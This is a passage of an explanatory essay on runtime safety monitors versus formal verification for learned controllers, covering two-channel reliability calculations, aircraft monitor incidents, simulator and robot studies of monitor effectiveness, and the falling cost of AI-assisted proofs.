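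Engineers interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) were less satisfied. They listed monitoring overhead among their difficulties, and one said that monitoring improved safety but reduced the performance of the whole system. An interviewee also complained that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor".

### Two channels, one possibly perfect

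*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to calculate how much safety a simple, trusted component can add to a complex one. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems, or channels, could shut down the reactor. The main channel had about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. It was allowed to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The backup was hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

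As with Waymo's driver and checker, engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels to get the system's failure rate, because both may fail on the same difficult case. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that the simple channel contains any fault that could make it fail, instead of its failure rate.

Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let r be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The pair can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect. Whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so

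P(both fail) ≤ p × r.

This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

Suppose the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most 1 in 10 million. Testing can establish the first figure with 95% confidence after about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, but it would take about 30 million to establish the combined figure directly. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they acknowledge that assessors had no experience in estimating them.

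The argument holds only if each channel can make the system safe by itself, the two share very little equipment, and the test demands resemble those in service. "Perfect" must also mean that the channel never causes a critical failure. This is a stronger claim than matching a specification, because the specification may be wrong, so a formal proof is good evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it.

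The calculation also treats both probabilities as known. In practice they are expert judgements, and a doubt about one channel can spread to the other. If the complex channel fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number, C, the probability of a common cause that defeats both channels. The limit becomes

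C + (1 − C) × p × r.

British nuclear guidance recommends claiming a probability of no less than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause failure. With that value, the limit in the example rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 99,000. Common causes account for 99% of the new limit, so even a perfect simple channel would barely reduce it.

Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that p is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that r is too. Their doubts add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the argument to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but they still have to deal with the dependence between assessors' beliefs.

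None of this helps a company whose checker is a neural network. Nobody can plausibly claim that a network judging city traffic is faultless, so the company has to measure how often the checker and the driving system fail together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that shared data and internal representations can make a learned evaluator fail along with the system it evaluates. The same concern applies to Waymo's testing.

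### What the calculation leaves out

Sizewell's two channels only had to shut down a reactor, whereas a learned controller usually has to keep a machine running. Needless interventions, shared sensors and a bad fallback can therefore cause accidents too. Littlewood and Rushby analyse part of this problem and describe two incidents that illustrate it.

In May 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. But the aircraft was stalling and did roll that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof that its code met the specification would not have prevented the incident.

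In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. A faulty computer was issuing the correct pumping commands but could not deliver them. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. This made the monitor depend on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

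Littlewood and Rushby assume that some larger system takes over after the alarm. In a Simplex architecture the fallback controller does this, and it can also fail. Extending their formula to include the fallback gives a rough upper limit on accidents per hour:

M + F(P + q) + nh.

Here F is how many times per hour the learned controller needs intervention, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and q is the chance that the fallback fails when needed. M is the rate of accidents from shared sensors and other common causes. The monitor intervenes needlessly n times per hour, and each needless intervention has a chance h of causing an accident.

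Suppose the learned controller needs rescuing once every 10,000 hours, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The fallback fails in one of every 100 rescues. Shared sensors cause an accident once every million hours. The monitor intervenes needlessly once every 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of those interventions causes an accident.

| Cause | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|
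| Imperfect monitor | 0.1 |
| Failing fallback | 1.0 |
| Shared sensors | 1.0 |
| Needless interventions | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.1 |

With these values, a perfect monitor would prevent only about 3% of the accidents, while a fallback that failed a tenth as often would prevent 29%. The figures are invented, and a real system might have a much worse monitor or a much better fallback.

### When the learned controller improves

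In the formula, halving F halves the accidents caused by monitor and fallback failures if P and q stay the same. But they may change, because the mistakes that remain after more training could be the ones the monitor and fallback handle worst.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in the driving simulator CARLA. They saved a neural network driver at five stages of training and paired each version with the same monitor, a conventional program that detected obstacles by lidar and triggered emergency braking. Each version attempted 2,400 trips, covering 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before any crash.

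The table compares the second version of the driver with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
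| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the fifth driver was safer than the second without the monitor but less safe than the second with it. When there were twice as many vehicles, the fifth driver had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor and 18% more with it. To keep the car as safe as it was with the second driver, the monitor would have had to prevent 66% of the fifth driver's crashes, but it prevented 60%. An engineer who assumed the monitor was as effective with the fifth driver as with the second would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

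The experiment was crude. Even the fifth version of the driver crashed every two to three and a half kilometres, and the researchers followed only one course of training. The difference in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance. The car with the monitor became safer at every level of traffic between the first version and the fifth. The monitor also made every version safer, though it could not have caused a crash in this test. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can happen, not that it is common.

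That is still enough to show that a company can't measure its monitor once, multiply the result by the failure rate of each new network, and skip testing the two together. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the company has to assess the whole system again after every change to the network. This makes runtime assurance somewhat less appealing for a company that retrains every month.

The problem affects monitors that catch only some dangers. If a sound proof shows that a monitor and its fallback keep the machine safe whatever the network commands, it doesn't matter which mistakes the network makes. A company that retrains its network often therefore has a reason to pay for a proven monitor. However, the proof won't cover changes in how often bad sensor data or a wrong specification causes trouble.

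Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. In the closest later test, *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) examined whether acting on a monitor's alarms is worthwhile. They studied simulated robot arms controlled by large neural networks that follow written instructions. They restarted the robots from saved moments 128,340 times to compare what happened when a robot carried on with what happened when it tried a scripted recovery. They used records of ordinary attempts to calculate how much is lost by stopping the task and starting it again.

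Suppose a share p of attempts will fail. If stopping a doomed attempt saves S on average and needlessly stopping a good one costs K, a monitor that detects every failure breaks even when the share of good attempts it interrupts is

p/(1 − p) × S/K.

In one of the two main tests, 13.7% of attempts failed. Stopping a doomed attempt at the very start saved the equivalent of about 0.23 resets, while stopping a good one wasted about 1.24. Even a monitor that detected every failure immediately would therefore do more harm than good if it interrupted more than about 3% of good attempts. A real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped moving, detected failures late, which lowered the limit to 1%, but it interrupted 7% of good attempts.

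Robots that fail less often need more accurate monitors. If only 1% of attempts failed, the perfect detector's limit would fall to about 0.2%. In the two main tests, no monitor did demonstrably better than leaving the robots alone. One type of monitor did so in three of six evaluations on robots that the researchers had deliberately made less reliable.

The choice of fallback also affected the overhead of monitoring, which fell by a factor of 3 to 13 when an alarm triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset.

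In every failure in this study, the robot ran out of time, so the study is a poor guide to cars or aircraft. If a failure could kill someone, S would be so large that many needless stops would be worth accepting. The calculation is more relevant to a warehouse or factory, where a failure usually causes a delay.

### Whether runtime assurance is cheaper

Published figures don't show whether runtime assurance takes less work than proof. The best-known figures for proof come from seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that proving seL4's 8,700 lines of code correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a person-day per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and new tools, and estimates that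 it could repeat the work in less than 10.

*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), written by a member of the seL4 team, puts seL4's cost at less than $400 per line, or about $3.5 million in total, excluding one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional high-grade security certification, which would come to $8.7 million. The comparison favours seL4 because it leaves out the tools, and it concerns computer security, not aircraft. Still, it suggests that proof need not cost more than traditional methods for a small, critical program.

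A monitor can be such a program, but a neural network can't. The effort needed to verify a network depends on computing time, the work of writing a specification, and how often engineers have to retrain the network before a proof succeeds. Nobody can estimate that effort for a network that drives by camera, because nobody knows how to complete the proof.

Runtime assurance could save aircraft manufacturers money. According to Littlewood and Rushby, ARP4754, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, suggests that a Level C main component with a Level A monitor can make up a Level A system. The manufacturer has to pay for the monitor but saves the difference between Level A and Level C work on the main component, which is a clear saving for conventional software. For a neural network that nobody can yet bring to Level A, certification may be possible only with the monitor.

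Runtime assurance also has costs that are easy to leave out of an estimate. The manufacturer needs a fallback and independent sensors, and must retest the whole system after retraining the network. It must also keep faults in the network from affecting the monitor, which can complicate the design, according to the 2023 interview study. Nvidia, for example, maintains a second driving stack, and Waymo employs remote staff.

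It is unclear whether anyone has published a direct comparison of the two approaches for the same learned controller. A fair comparison would have to cover several years of retraining and operation, because a monitor that looks cheap at launch may keep costing money by intervening when it doesn't need to.

For example, suppose a verified controller costs £10 million more to develop than a monitored one, and the monitor stops each machine needlessly once a week, at £100 a stop. A fleet of 1,000 machines loses £5.2 million a year, so the proof pays for itself in about two years if it eliminates these stops. A fleet of 20 machines loses £104,000 a year, so the proof would take 96 years to pay for itself. Having to repeat the proof after retraining would lengthen both periods.

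### How AI changes the cost of proof

AI is making proofs much less work to write. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested a system on seL4's proofs. The system proved some theorems unaided and completed others after receiving the first part of an expert's proof. On average, it saved 71.1% of the expert's effort. However, the test assumes that the expert has already started the proof correctly, which may be the hardest part.

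*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used Claude to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, in the form that runs on the processor. The AI agents worked for a combined 2,153 hours. The researchers spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions, not counting rented computers or their own time. A flat subscription may understate the cost of processing the project's 174 billion tokens, or fragments of text.

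Completing an entire project is harder than proving individual properties. In *Vero* (2026), which tested AI agents on whole software projects, two of the cheaper configurations proved specifications for about $0.50 per specification. But each configuration completed only two projects, at an average of $317 per project for one and $464 for the other. With more reasoning, the second configuration spent 3.1 times as much and completed 27 projects, at about $107 per project. For most agents, a typical unfinished attempt cost more than a successful one.

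Someone still has to decide what to prove. *SWE-Proof* (2026) found that when AI agents already had a specification for a software repair, requiring them to prove the repair changed the amount of text they processed by less than 6%. The agents were already using the proof tool voluntarily, so this figure understates the work that proof adds. But the result suggests that writing the specification may come to take more work than the proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a network for a computer chip that one person designed and verified with AI agents within weeks. It similarly concludes that AI has reduced the work needed to produce proofs but has not, by itself, reduced the work needed to trust them.

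All these results concern conventional software and hardware, so they directly reduce the work of verifying a monitor, a switch or a simple fallback. AI can also help verify learned controllers, by building better verifiers or searching for certificates, but making proofs easier to write doesn't provide a specification of safe city driving.

Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream, but notes that it is uncommon today even among engineers who build aircraft and medical devices. If that happens, runtime assurance may benefit first, because its trusted parts are the kind of software that AI already helps verify.

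### Where customers might buy proofs

Manufacturers may well buy proofs mainly for monitors and fallbacks, because these components are usually smaller than the learned controller and their proofs can survive its retraining. A proof also supports the claim that a monitor may be perfect, which the two-channel calculation requires. Zheng and colleagues recommend this approach for systems with large neural networks. They would focus proof on the parts engineers can specify and analyse, derive monitors from the verified properties, and keep a verified controller as a backup.

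Proof can also address needless interventions. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes monitors that check during operation whether a certificate of the kind ARIA favours still holds. The probability of a false alarm has a guaranteed limit, which would interest an operator who loses money every time a machine stops. The monitors' ability to detect real problems can only be measured, not guaranteed.

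Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that guidance for nuclear power, aviation and space is converging on an independent monitor with hard limits. Their company builds such a system. The documents they cite include a proposed rule, roadmaps, an unfinished standard and research papers, which they acknowledge don't amount to a single certification regime. But if the trend continues, more manufacturers will need monitors that can withstand close inspection.

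Manufacturers have so far sold monitors without publishing proofs of them, which weakens this case. Regulators may continue to accept tests and conventional development records. Where common-cause failures dominate, as in the British nuclear example, a second kind of sensor may improve safety more than a proof of the monitor's code. Grosvenor and colleagues cite nuclear experience that the main common-cause concern in digital control systems is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the usual defence is to use differently designed systems.

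Verified controllers have better prospects where there is no safe fallback. Littlewood and Rushby concluded that a monitor was probably the wrong design for the system on Flight 903, because a false alarm was so dangerous and the available data could not reliably distinguish a fault from a violent manoeuvre. They suggested changing the underlying system instead, for example by adding redundancy. A manufacturer in a similar position with a learned controller might pay to verify the controller.

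Many functions without a safe fallback, such as landing an airliner by camera, are also hard to verify. A controller that keeps part of a power grid stable would be a better candidate for verification, because it has a few numerical inputs and well-understood physics but no quick way to stop. Even there, a conventional controller may already work, so a learned one has to perform well enough to justify developing and verifying it.

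Verified controllers could also be the better choice where interventions are too expensive, as in the fleet of 1,000 machines. The manufacturer would save that money only if the regulator let it remove the monitor or set the monitor to intervene less often. The regulator might not agree, because even Dalrymple and colleagues wanted a monitor and a backup for a proven controller.

A manufacturer could instead use a partial proof to reduce how often the learned controller needs rescuing. In the earlier example with 3.1 accidents per million hours, halving the number of rescues would prevent about 18% of accidents, six times as many as perfecting the monitor. But it would prevent none if the monitor became twice as likely to miss the remaining cases and the fallback twice as likely to fail in them. The manufacturer would have to test whether this had happened, because the proof of the controller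 would not show it.
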